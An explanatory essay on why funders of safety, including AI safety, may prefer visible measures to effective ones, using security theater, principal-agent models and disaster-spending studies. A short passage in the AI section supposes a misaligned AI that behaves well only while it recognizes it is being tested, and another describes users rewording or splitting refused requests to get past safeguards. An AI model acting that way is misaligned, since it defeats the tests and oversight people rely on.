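# Why funders may favor visible AI safety measures over effective ones

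## What counts as a visible measure, an effective measure and a funder

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. Legislatures, philanthropies and the companies that build the systems pay for this work. Like anyone who buys protection against rare disasters, they cannot easily tell, when no disaster comes, whether the protection worked or they never needed it.

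Since the early 2000s, critics of security policy have argued that funders tend to favor measures they can show to an audience over less visible measures that would do more good. The argument developed in debates about airport and border security after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Whether it holds for AI safety depends partly on what "visible" and "effective" mean and on whom the funders have to satisfy.

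### Visibility and effectiveness

A visible measure is a safety measure whose existence or completion outsiders can check, such as a guard in a lobby or a published test report. A hidden measure is one they cannot check. It may be secret, like an undercover investigation, or too technical for most people to judge, or its only sign of success may be that harm does not happen. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) makes a similar distinction between counterterrorism measures that voters can observe, each directed at one kind of attack, and general measures that voters cannot observe.

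A measure is visible if people can confirm that it is in place, whether or not they can tell if it works. Anyone can see that a guard is at his desk, for example, but few people can tell whether he would stop an intruder.

Effectiveness is how much a measure reduces expected harm, which is the severity of each possible bad event multiplied by its probability, added up over all the events. Cost-effectiveness is the reduction in expected harm per unit of money. If H₀ is the expected harm without the measure, H₁ the expected harm with it, and C its cost, then:

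effectiveness = H₀ − H₁

cost-effectiveness = (H₀ − H₁) / C

A measure can make people safer and still not be worth its cost. In *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes a maternity ward where every baby wore an ankle bracelet with a radio tag, which would set off an alarm if someone carried the child through the doors. By his figures, the United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, against some 4 million births a year, so a baby's chance of abduction was about 1 in 375,000. On the generous assumption that a bracelet costs one dollar per baby and prevents every abduction, hospitals would spend about $375,000 for each abduction prevented. At ten dollars per baby, they would spend $3.75 million. Infant mortality, at 1 in 145, was a risk more than 2,500 times larger, and the same money might have done more good if spent on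 reducing it. In *An Enormous Waste of Money* (2004), an interview with Jennifer Barrett of Newsweek, Schneier said that asking whether a measure will make people safer is the wrong question, because many measures that would are not worth their price.

Visibility and effectiveness can vary independently, as four ordinary examples show.

| | Reduces harm a good deal | Reduces harm little |
|---|---|---|
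| **Visible** | Seat belts in a car | A guard who glances at photo IDs in an office lobby |
| **Hidden** | Detective work that ends a plot before the public hears of it | Steel sheets under a floodwall that do not reach deep enough |

The lobby guard is one of Schneier's own examples. In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he observed that nobody had ever explained how checking that a visitor has a photo ID improves security. His example of detective work was the London police, who used ordinary investigation to catch a group planning to bomb airliners with liquid explosives. The same investigation would have worked whatever target or explosive the plotters had chosen.

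### The taxpayer and the floodwall

Engineers built many of New Orleans's floodwalls from vertical concrete panels attached to steel sheets driven into the levee, according to *Myths of Katrina*. The steel holds the panels in place against high water and blocks water from seeping underneath. A taxpayer who helped pay for such a wall can see the concrete but not how deep the steel goes.

Economists call her the principal, the person who wants a job done, and the public agency that builds the wall her agent, which does the job and knows more about how it is done. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to use resources for other ends when nobody can check. The agency could drive the steel only half as deep as planned and spend the savings on something she will notice, such as a promenade along the top. In dry years, she would not be able to tell that the wall was weaker.

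*Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular introduction to that year's economics prize, attributes the problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect observation. If the agency cared about flooding as much as the taxpayer does, she would not need to inspect anything, and if she could see the steel, the agency's motives would matter much less.

Paying for results does not easily solve the problem. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their model, workers shift effort toward the tasks that are measured. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking. A city that paid its builders by the foot of visible wall would risk getting tall concrete on short steel. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that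 weak incentives, or even a fixed salary, may serve the employer better in such jobs. In 1979 Holmström and Steven Shavell had separately shown that payment should depend on every outcome that carries information about what the worker did. The taxpayer could therefore want payment to depend on a probe reading of the steel's depth, which photographs of the wall don't show.

Something close to this happened in New Orleans. As Rogers and colleagues (2015) recount in *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee Board*, the US Army Corps of Engineers ran a load test on steel sheets to limit costs and misread the results. It concluded that the sheets needed to go down only 17 feet, when the right depth was between 31 and 46 feet. The decision saved about $100 million but made the walls much less reliable. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, floodwalls on two of the city's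 canals gave way before the water reached their tops. On this account the engineers made a mistake and did not shirk, so this was not strictly a case of moral hazard. The distinction made little difference to residents, who could not have detected either the mistake or shirking.

### Where "security theater" comes from

Schneier coined the phrase "security theater" in 2003, and Barry Popik's entry *Security Theater* traces it to *Beyond Fear*, his book on security and terrorism from that year. In *America's Flimsy Fortress* (2004), Schneier described it as "ways of making people feel safer without actually improving anything". He mostly criticized American responses to the 2001 attacks. For instance, the National Guard troops in airports in the following months had no bullets in their guns.

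The idea rests on a distinction between being secure and feeling secure. How secure people are depends on how likely various harms are and how well the countermeasures work. How secure they feel depends on how they react to those risks and countermeasures, so they can feel more or less secure than they are.

Schneier did not think security theater was always a waste, and he said so more explicitly over time. In 2007 he argued that when people are more afraid than the facts warrant, a measure that mainly reassures them can bring their fear closer to the actual risk. His examples included the baby bracelets and tamper-resistant medicine packaging, which a poisoner can defeat with a syringe. He even thought the troops with empty guns were probably the right measure for a jittery public. He objected to politicians and corporations substituting reassurance for the hard work of protection, which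 he thought they usually did.

His definitions also differ slightly. In 2004 and 2009 he defined theater by its effect, as measures that improve nothing, and in 2007 by its purpose, as security designed primarily to make people feel secure. A measure's effect is easier to investigate than its purpose, but few measures achieve nothing, so a workable definition of security theater is measures that make people feel safer while doing little to make them safer. Many visible measures are not theater in this sense, including seat belts and the reinforced cockpit doors that Schneier counts among the few changes that have made flying safer since 2001.

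In *Rational Astrologies and Security*, John Kelsey and Schneier (2025) compare security theater with "rational astrologies", a term they take from Randy Steve Waldman. A rational astrology is something that people treat as though it works, for social or institutional reasons, on little evidence or even against the evidence. Security theater reassures people who do not understand security, while a rational astrology can protect the person who chose it. An organization may need to persuade regulators, customers or a jury that it did all it could, even where nobody has a good solution. Kelsey and Schneier argue that both habits are rational for the people who make the decisions.

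### The main kinds of AI safety work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of practices for managing the risks of AI, some of which test systems. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, often by looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety restrictions. In an audit, someone independent checks whether a developer's claims are true, whether the developer follows the rules that apply to it, or whether a program works.

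Other work involves changing the systems or trying to understand them. Safeguards against misuse make it harder for people to do harm with a model. Developers filter the model's inputs and outputs, vet customers before giving them access, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Alignment researchers try to make models act in line with human intentions and values, and so to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn why it produces the outputs it does.

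Two further kinds of work, monitoring and incident reporting, begin mostly once people are using a system. Monitoring means watching the system in operation, including its inputs, outputs and sometimes written reasoning, so that staff can step in when something looks wrong. Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it.

Few of these activities are wholly visible or wholly hidden. Developers commonly publish their test results in a "system card", which also gives basic details of how they trained and tested the model. Any journalist can confirm that the card exists, but judging whether the tests were thorough enough takes expertise and often special access to the model. For example, Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. Testers often miss bugs, particularly when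 they have limited access or resources. Alignment and interpretability research is less visible still. A legislator can count the papers, but would struggle to say whether any of them made a model safer.

### Who pays, and whom they must satisfy

The funders of AI safety are governments, philanthropies and companies. Legislators approve public money for government agencies to spend, and must justify the spending to voters. Philanthropies answer to their donors and boards. Company executives answer to shareholders, and the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics* gives this relationship as the standard example of principal and agent. Executives must also reassure customers and regulators.

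All three have committed money to preparing society for AI's effects, a neighboring field. Bengio and colleagues list seed grants of up to £200,000 each from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They also list a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on resilience, and $10 million from the company Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact.

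Each funder is both an agent and a principal. A legislator is the agent of the voters and the principal of the agency that spends the money. A foundation's program officer is the agent of the board and the principal of the researchers who receive the grants. A funder may therefore favor visible measures for two reasons. She may be unable to judge hidden work, or she may know that the hidden work matters more but find visible work easier to defend to the people she answers to. Better technical advice would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

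### Three claims in one

Schneier told Barrett that politicians tend to pick visible measures "even if they are less effective". For example, he said nobody would see the FBI training its agents in Arabic, but everyone would see officers fingerprinting foreigners at the border, a program whose cost he put at $10 billion. His remark combines three claims that need different evidence, and he supported it with examples but no measurements.

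One claim is that funders prefer visible measures to hidden ones because they are visible. To test it, a researcher would offer voters, officials or donors a choice between a visible and a hidden measure of equal cost and effectiveness, or look for funders whose choices change when an audience is watching. A list of visible purchases is not enough evidence, because funders may have bought those things for other reasons. The preference can also be reasonable, since a funder who cannot trust the people acting on her behalf has good reason to buy what she can check.

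A separate claim is that the visible measures are less effective, or at least less cost-effective, than the hidden ones funders passed over. Showing this requires estimates of how much harm each kind of measure reduces and how much it costs. The estimates might come from controlled trials, records of attacks and accidents, or covert tests, in which security staff do not know they are being tested. Visibility alone doesn't show that a measure is less effective, because some measures work partly by being seen, as when a checkpoint deters an amateur attacker.

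The remaining claim is that funders' preference for visible measures has changed where money goes. Testing it requires budgets and an estimate of what funders would have spent if visibility had not mattered. A legislature that funds a visible program with new money may have taken nothing from less visible work. If it pays for the program by cutting that work, the loss depends on how much harm each would reduce per dollar. Funders could also strongly prefer visible measures but never act on that preference, because a statute or an earlier commitment has already fixed where the money goes.

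## Why elections can reward spending that voters can see

Schneier explained politicians' preference for visible measures largely by the public's need to feel safe. Political scientists and economists have built models in which politicians show the same preference even though voters are calm and reason correctly from what they know. These voters must decide whether to keep a government in office, but they can observe only part of what it did with their money.

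A mathematical model of this kind can show that a preference for visible spending would be reasonable under certain conditions. Election results and surveys are needed to find out whether real voters and officials have that preference.

### Distrust and the demand for visible defense

In Bueno de Mesquita's 2007 model of counterterrorism, the players are a government, a terrorist organization and the voters, treated here as one person for simplicity. The government can buy visible defenses, each directed at one kind of attack, or hidden ones, such as intelligence work, which help against every kind. It can also divert the money to its own ends, such as jobs for supporters or outright theft, which economists call rent-seeking. The voter cannot tell hidden spending from diverted money, because she can check neither.

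The government divides the budget, the terrorists then choose the kind of attack from which they expect to gain the most, and the voter decides whether to reelect the government. She cannot base her vote on work she cannot see, but she can set a standard for visible defense and for other public goods, such as roads, and vote out a government that falls short. A government that wants to stay in office will meet the standard and do as it likes with the rest of the money.

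Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the government spends more on visible defenses than is best for people's safety. The exception is a government that wants the same things as the voter. It would choose the safest mix of defenses even if she left the whole budget to its judgment.

An invented example, much simpler than his model, shows why distrust has this effect. Suppose a dollar of hidden work protects people twice as well as a dollar of visible defense, but the government diverts a share *d* of the money the voter leaves for hidden work. Each dollar she leaves then buys 2(1 − *d*) times as much protection as a dollar spent on visible defense. Hidden work is therefore the better buy if the government diverts 30 percent (1.4 times as much protection), but not if it diverts 60 percent (0.8 times as much). The two are equal at 50 percent. More generally, if hidden work protects *k* times as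 well, visible defense is the better buy once the diverted share exceeds 1 − 1/*k*, which is 80 percent when hidden work is five times as good.

Each of the first few guards at an airport probably adds more protection than the hundredth, so a sensible voter would want some visible and some hidden defense. To reflect this, let protection equal √*v* + 2√*h*, where *v* is visible spending and *h* is the hidden spending that reaches its purpose, both in millions of dollars. The budget is $100 million. The table compares an honest government with one that diverts three quarters of all the money the voter does not tie to visible defense.

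| | Visible | Hidden | Diverted | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest government, best mix | 20 | 80 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Diverting government, voter demands nothing visible | 0 | 25 | 75 | 10.0 |
| Diverting government, voter demands 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 13.4 |
| Diverting government, voter demands 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 14.1 |

With the diverting government, the voter does best by demanding $50 million of visible defense. That is $30 million more than the ideal budget spends on guards and cameras. But if she followed an expert's advice to cut her demand to $20 million, protection would fall from 14.1 to 13.4, because the government would pocket three quarters of the savings. Economists call this outcome second-best, meaning that it is the best available while an underlying problem remains, in this case the voter's inability to check.

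The voter in this example already knows that hidden work protects better, so a campaign to inform her would achieve nothing. She would gain from anything that reduced diversion, such as giving a legislative committee she trusts access to secret budgets. The more money the government diverts, the more visible defense she should demand. If it diverted 90 percent of the untied money, she should demand about $71 million of visible defense. This matches Bueno de Mesquita's finding that the distortion is especially severe when governments care a lot about rents, or less about counterterrorism than voters do.

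He also suggests a remedy in which voters make reelection more attractive to the government, for example by asking for less in areas other than security. Voters can only hold the government to a standard it is willing to meet to stay in office. If it must also deliver excellent roads and schools, it may decide that another term is not worth the effort and take what it can now.

### Attackers who change tactics

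The model includes both distrust and the terrorists' ability to replace one kind of attack with another. That ability makes visible defenses less useful than they look.

Suppose a group can choose among three kinds of attack, with expected harms of 10, 9 and 8, and picks the most harmful. A checkpoint that stops the worst kind reduces expected harm only from 10 to 9, because the group switches to the next worst. Detective work that cuts the harm from every kind by a fifth reduces expected harm from 10 to 8, because the group can't do more harm by switching. If the group had a dozen similar options, the checkpoint would do even less for the money. Bueno de Mesquita finds that overspending on visible defense is particularly severe when terrorists have many tactics to choose from.

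In the model, the visible defenses are always the narrow ones. Real defenses can have one property without the other, and some of the model's results depend on visibility while others depend on narrowness.

Voters favor visible spending because they cannot see the rest, and they would do so even if the country's only threat were flooding. Narrow defenses give a poor return because opponents notice them and attack elsewhere, which would happen even if voters could inspect every line of the budget. Extra capacity in hospital emergency rooms is visible and helps after almost any attack, so attackers do little to reduce its value by switching methods. A secret search procedure for one type of bomb is narrow, but attackers cannot deliberately avoid a defense they do not know about. How much a country loses by favoring visible measures therefore depends partly on how many of them are also narrow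 and easy to avoid.

### Politicians who want to look competent

Visible spending can win votes even when nobody diverts money. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, asked why governments do well at providing some public goods and badly at others that matter as much or more. Their main example is India, which had prevented famines since independence while chronic malnutrition persisted. They quote the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who compared the deaths from malnutrition to 300 jumbo jet crashes a day.

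In their model the voter wants to know how able the government is, because after the election its ability alone will determine what she gets. She cannot observe ability directly. She also cannot observe how the government divides its effort and resources. She sees only results, which depend on three things:

*z*ⱼ = τ + *e*ⱼ + εⱼ

Here *z*ⱼ is the result in area *j*, τ is the government's ability, *e*ⱼ is the effort and money it puts into that area, and εⱼ is noise, meaning everything else that affects the result or blurs the voter's view of it. The noise averages zero but varies more in some areas than in others. In this example, famine prevention is the area with little noise, since a famine is concentrated in time and place, and malnutrition is the area with a lot.

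Before the election the voter forms an estimate of ability. She starts from what she would expect of an average government, τ̄. She then looks at each result, subtracts the effort she expected the government to make, and treats what remains as evidence of ability:

estimate of τ = [*h*₀τ̄ + *h*₁(*z*₁ − *e*₁\*) + *h*₂(*z*₂ − *e*₂\*)] / (*h*₀ + *h*₁ + *h*₂)

The starred terms are the efforts she expected. Each *h* is a precision, which is 1 divided by a variance, so noisier evidence gets less weight.

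Suppose ability varies among governments with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 for famine and 4 for malnutrition. The precisions, which are the inverses of these variances, are 1, 1 and 0.25, and they add up to 2.25. The voter gives the famine result a weight of 1/2.25, or about 0.44, and the malnutrition result a weight of 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. The remaining 0.44 stays on the voter's starting expectation. A unit of effort against famine therefore raises the government's reputation by about 0.44, four times as much as the same effort against malnutrition. If the burden of effort in each area rises with the square of the amount, and effort in one area does not affect the burden in the other, the government will put four times as much effort into preventing famine as into preventing malnutrition.

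This calculation does not depend on how much the voter values each good. Mani and Mukand point out that the government would favor the clearer outcome even if citizens got no benefit from it. The voter expects the extra effort against famine and allows for it, so the government does not improve its reputation. It must keep making the effort, however, because she would mistake any shortfall for incompetence.

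Better measurement changes the result without changing anyone's motives. If regular surveys of children's weight reduced the noise in the malnutrition figures to 1, all three weights would become one third. Credit for work on malnutrition would triple, and credit for work on famine would fall by a quarter.

Mani and Mukand use "visibility" to mean how well voters can judge the government's competence from a good's results, not whether outsiders can confirm that a measure is in place. Literacy rates are easy to observe, but they also depend on parents and teachers, so literacy has low visibility in this sense. The voter in Mani and Mukand's model would wait for a result before rewarding the government, while Bueno de Mesquita's voter would reward it for posting a guard at an airport.

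Voters may wait a long time to learn how well a government has protected them against rare disasters. In a dry year, they can tell almost nothing about the quality of a levee, so it barely affects their judgment of the government until a storm tests it. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) uses the example of a hurricane, which politicians do not cause but whose damage depends on maintenance and emergency preparedness, which they do influence. Voters who turn against a government after a hurricane may therefore be drawing a sensible conclusion from new evidence rather than blaming it for the weather. The prospect of being judged this way gives politicians some reason to care about hidden measures, though a weak one if the next storm is likely to arrive after they have left office.

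More democracy can strengthen the bias toward visible spending. Mani and Mukand measure democracy by *D*, the probability that the government has to face an election. When *D* is higher, the government works harder overall, but its reputation also becomes more valuable, so it shifts effort toward the clearer outcome. In their basic model, the gap between the two areas widens as *D* rises, provided that the areas compete for the same resources and that costs do not rise too steeply.

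Their finding that the gap eventually narrows comes from an extension in which ability multiplies effort, so the same effort achieves more under an able government. Low expectations can then be self-fulfilling. If voters expect the government to do little about malnutrition, they put any improvement down to luck, and the government has no reason to try. From there, more democracy at first increases only the effort against famine. Past some intermediate level of democracy, the reward for working on malnutrition outweighs the effort, so the government begins to work on it seriously and the gap shrinks. Public campaigns could have a similar effect by raising voters' expectations.

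Mani and Mukand support the model with comparisons between countries. They cite one count in which famines killed about 70 million people in the twentieth century, fewer than 100,000 of them in democracies. Another study they cite found poorer immunization coverage in democracies than in autocracies. Both findings fit the theory, but democracies and autocracies differ in many other ways, and Mani and Mukand call for empirical work on how visibility affects government spending.

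### Paying for what can be measured

Both election models draw partly on the theory of jobs with several tasks in Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Bueno de Mesquita cites the paper, and Mani and Mukand describe their main result as a political application of its insight.

Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. An hour of work takes the same effort whichever of these he spends it on. He also enjoys his work up to a point, say 40 hours a week, so he will work that long for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides the time. If the owner wants 30 hours of careful work and 10 hours spent keeping to the schedule, he will divide his time that way.

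Now the owner offers the contractor a bonus for finishing on time. Only the hours he spends on the schedule earn him extra, so he moves all his time from careful work to the schedule, however small the bonus. If a job done without any care is worthless to the owner, she does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

Usually the two kinds of work compete less completely, and some bonus makes sense. When the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit of measured work is:

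bonus = *m* − *s* × *u*

where *m* is the value of another unit of measured work, *u* is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and *s* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If *m* is 10, *u* is 8 and *s* is one half, the bonus should be 6. If the unmeasured work is worth 25 per unit, the formula gives −2.5, and the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. Sometimes the tasks help each other, so that doing more of one makes the other easier. Then *s* is negative and the bonus should exceed *m*. When the measurements are noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the bonus shrinks toward zero.

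Rewarding visible safety measures does the most damage when they draw on the same people and money as valuable hidden work. It does little damage when the two use separate resources, and it helps when the visible work supports the hidden work.

Holmström and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. She can limit what employees do besides their main work, too, because removing a competing activity has much the same effect as paying for the neglected task.

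Voters have fewer of these options than employers do. A voter cannot put a government on a fixed salary and trust it to follow her wishes, because the government either keeps office or loses it. Mani and Mukand note that this makes the incentives inevitably strong and the problem worse than in employment. Governments can still use employers' methods with their own agencies. A legislature can pay one agency for completed inspections and give another a steady budget for work that nobody can count.

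### Why voters may punish prevention

Distrust can lead voters to demand more spending of a kind they can check, but it can also lead them to punish spending. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) develops a model to explain weak policies on climate change and natural disasters. In the model, politicians know their own motives and voters do not. Voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, but they still reelect these incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

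In an invented example, 90 of 100 politicians are public-spirited and 10 have friends in the construction business. All 10 with construction friends would propose an expensive levee program, and so would 9 of the public-spirited politicians, who have studied the river. A voter who hears the proposal should put the chance that its sponsor is corrupt at 10 in 19, or 53 percent, compared with 10 percent for politicians in general. She might want the levee and still prefer not to reelect its sponsor. Some public-spirited politicians see this and decide not to propose the program. If only 3 of the 90 still propose it, the chance that a sponsor is corrupt rises to 10 in 13, or 77 percent, which gives those 3 even more reason to drop it.

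This seems to conflict with Bueno de Mesquita's result, in which the suspicious voter rewards spending. In his model, she can see the defense itself, which proves that the money reached its purpose, whereas a large sum for prevention in a budget proves only that the government spent it, perhaps on its friends. Together, the two models suggest that distrust should favor prevention that people can inspect and hold back general spending on prevention even when the amounts are public.

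Voters can punish politicians over prevention even if nobody suspects them of greed. In *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), an incumbent faces a possible natural disaster and may or may not know more than the average voter about how likely it is. She loses office if she does nothing and disaster strikes. If she acts, voters may later decide that the measures were unnecessary and wasteful, and punish her. A successful measure is easier to call wasteful because it prevents the disaster that would have shown the need for it.

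All these explanations assume that voters know roughly what the government spends on prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys that found strong support for prevention. It suggests a simpler reason why prevention may win few votes, which is that people seldom hear about it, while they do hear about relief after a disaster makes the news. In that case, politicians would gain by publicizing their prevention work, and the elaborate reasoning in Gailmard and Patty's model would be unnecessary.

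### How well the assumptions fit AI safety

People who misuse AI can switch methods, much like the attackers Bueno de Mesquita describes. If a company's safeguard blocks someone's request for help with a cyberattack, he can reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts or try another company's model. If a law requires a published test for one dangerous use, he may learn from it which uses have received less attention. Narrow, visible measures therefore lose some of their value against him, though they lose less against an amateur who gives up at the first refusal. Measures that help whatever method he chooses, such as repairing the software he hopes to attack, keep more of their value.

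Accidents do not shift to new targets in response to safety measures. If one hospital tests an AI system for errors in reading medical records, that does not make errors more likely at a hospital that has not tested it. A narrow measure against such errors therefore keeps its full value, and the part of the model that depends on switching targets no longer applies. The voter's distrust still matters, however, and may lead her to demand more visible testing than an ideal budget would contain.

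Misalignment could resemble an accident or an attack. It is like an accident if a system pursues unintended aims in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A system that could recognize a test and behave well until it ended would be more like an attacker who studies the checkpoint, and a published, predictable test would be a weak defense against it.

The model's link between visible and narrow measures also holds only loosely:

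| | Aimed at one kind of harm | Useful against many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | A published test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks | A public system for reporting AI incidents |
| **Hidden** | An undisclosed filter for one type of request | Alignment research that few outsiders can judge |

A legislature that insists on visible measures could therefore choose broad ones, and it would then lose less by insisting on visibility than the government in Bueno de Mesquita's model does.

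A more serious problem is that the voter in his model knows how well each kind of defense works. Her demand for visible spending is reasonable because she can compare the protection it buys with what hidden work would provide after some of the money is diverted. In the simple example, she needed to know *k*, how many times more protection a dollar buys when spent on hidden work instead of visible work. For AI safety, experts may be unable to estimate *k* even roughly, since they often cannot tell how much a given test or research program has reduced the risk. A voter can then confirm that a company ran a test, and so that the money was not stolen, but not that the test made anyone safer. Unless she has some other reason to believe in the test, the argument that her demand is the best available fails.

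Ignorance among experts also limits the remedies. A trusted inspector with access to secret work can report whether an agency or company did what it promised. But if nobody knows how to tell a safe system from one that has avoided harm by luck, the inspector can't tell either. The company knows more than the public about what it did, but it may be just as unsure whether its system is safe, which would leave the inspector no private knowledge of the result to uncover.

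In Mani and Mukand's formula, if the variance of ability stays at 1 but the noise variances rise from 1 and 4 to 100 and 400, the weights fall from 0.44 and 0.11 to about 0.01 and 0.0025. Effort on the clearer outcome still earns four times the credit, but the credit for either is so small that an official seeking a reputation for competence would have little reason to work on either. When results are this hard to read, the model predicts general neglect more than heavy spending on the visible side. Large visible programs would then need another explanation, such as voters who reward the existence of a measure without waiting for its results.

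Voters are only one audience for AI safety spending. Foundation boards and company executives can meet the people they fund, hire specialists to read their work, and replace a bonus with steady support. This makes them more like Holmström and Milgrom's employer than like a voter, who has a single yes-or-no choice every few years. They can also pay for visible and hidden work from separate budgets, so success in one does not draw people away from the other, but they still have to justify the hidden budget to those above them.

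## What voters and legislators reward in practice

Disasters let researchers check the election models against real votes. Governments spend money on prevention, such as levees and emergency training, and on relief, such as repairs and payments to victims. Voters can usually see relief more easily than prevention.

### Votes for relief, none for prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the counties' votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programs into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and prevention (they call it preparedness), such as flood control. They then estimated an equation of this form:

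vote share = county + year + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × prevention + β₄ × previous vote share + error

The vote share is the percentage won by the party that holds the White House. Damage and spending cover the three years before the election, and each enters as the natural logarithm of one plus the dollars per person. The county term accounts for anything constant about a place, such as its usual exposure to hurricanes, and the year term accounts for anything that affects the whole country, such as a recession. The estimates therefore come from changes in a county's spending that differ from the national trend.

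In the version that also accounts for earlier prevention spending, the relief coefficient β₂ is 0.454. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains about 0.77 percentage points there, because 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) = 0.77. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient for prevention is −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Noisy data do not explain the difference, because even at the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, the same increase in prevention spending would gain the party only about 0.1 percentage points.

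The prevention spending that voters ignored was a good investment. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. That is a return of $7.37 for each dollar spent. Prevention such as a levee keeps working in later cycles, so Healy and Malhotra added those benefits, reduced them for wear and interest, and estimated a total return of about $15 per dollar. This estimate is rough, with a standard error that implies a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, so the next project might return less.

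From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on prevention. Relief spending per person rose from $5.00 in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Prevention spending per person fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism. A government seeking votes would have shifted spending toward relief, but federal disaster officials told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly from criticism of how the government had treated victims of the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

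Healy and Malhotra propose five reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore prevention.

| Explanation | The idea | Concerns visibility? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectiveness | Relief often goes to individuals, while prevention is a shared good | No | Only direct relief payments earned votes |
| Observability and media priming | The benefits of prevention are hard to see, and reporters cover relief | Yes | Larger projects earned no more votes; no data on media coverage |
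| Temporal attribution | Prevention may pay off after the government that bought it has gone | Partly | Projects finished within one term earned no votes either |
| Counterfactual calculation | Nobody sees the damage that would have happened without the project | Yes | No test |
| Shortsightedness | Voters care mostly about immediate benefits | No | Spending in the final year had much the same effect as spending over three years |

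The results in the table give limited support to the idea that voters reward visibility. Shared forms of relief, such as clearing debris and fighting fires, earned no votes, even though residents can easily see crews hauling away fallen trees. Voters seem to have rewarded money paid directly to them. It is unclear whether they would also reward prevention spending delivered this way, because only 0.4 percent of prevention spending went to individuals.

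Some of the other tests are weak. Voters may not notice a big levee project if no newspaper covers it, so a project's size is a poor measure of what they saw. Comparing one year of spending with three shows whether voters forget, but not how much they value benefits decades away.

One federal program tried to make prevention more prominent. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked directly with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percent higher in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. They also mention, in passing and without data, that voters may have encouraged too much spending on airport security, which they call "highly observable and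 salient".

### Visible projects in African elections

Marx (2017), in *Elections as Incentives*, made a more direct comparison by matching World Bank development projects with local results from 61 national elections in 23 African countries. He classed infrastructure and social services, such as roads, water, schools and health care, as visible, and compared them with agriculture, industry, finance and governance.

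A government might hurry to finish projects where it is already popular, which would make finished projects appear to win votes even if they did not. Marx therefore looked for delays that had little to do with local politics. A project is less likely to be finished on schedule if its World Bank team leader is managing many others when it falls due. Using only the variation in completion that came from these workloads, he found that finishing a visible project raised the incumbent's vote share by 13 percentage points, while finishing a project in the other sectors had no effect.

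Governments acted as if they knew this. The completion rate for visible projects rose by 13 percent with each year closer to an election, while the rate for other projects did not measurably change. Governments did not start more projects before elections, so they apparently preferred finishing projects to starting them. The steady completion rate for other projects is some evidence that attention to visible projects need not take away from the rest.

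The two groups of projects differ in more than visibility. For instance, the visible ones mostly provide public goods, while the others do more for individuals and private firms. A preference for private benefits, which fits the American data well, therefore does not easily explain Marx's result. His best evidence for visibility is that governments also won votes for completing the less visible projects in areas where people followed the media closely. If voters simply cared more about roads than about farming, better access to news should not have mattered so much.

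Marx did not compare what the projects achieved per dollar. A finished clinic may be what a district needed most, so his results support the claim that voters reward visible work, but not that such work is less effective.

### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that American voters value prevention, even if they ignore it in practice. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using quotas and weights instead of a random sample. In 2021, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. By 2023, when the COVID-19 pandemic was less on people's minds, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

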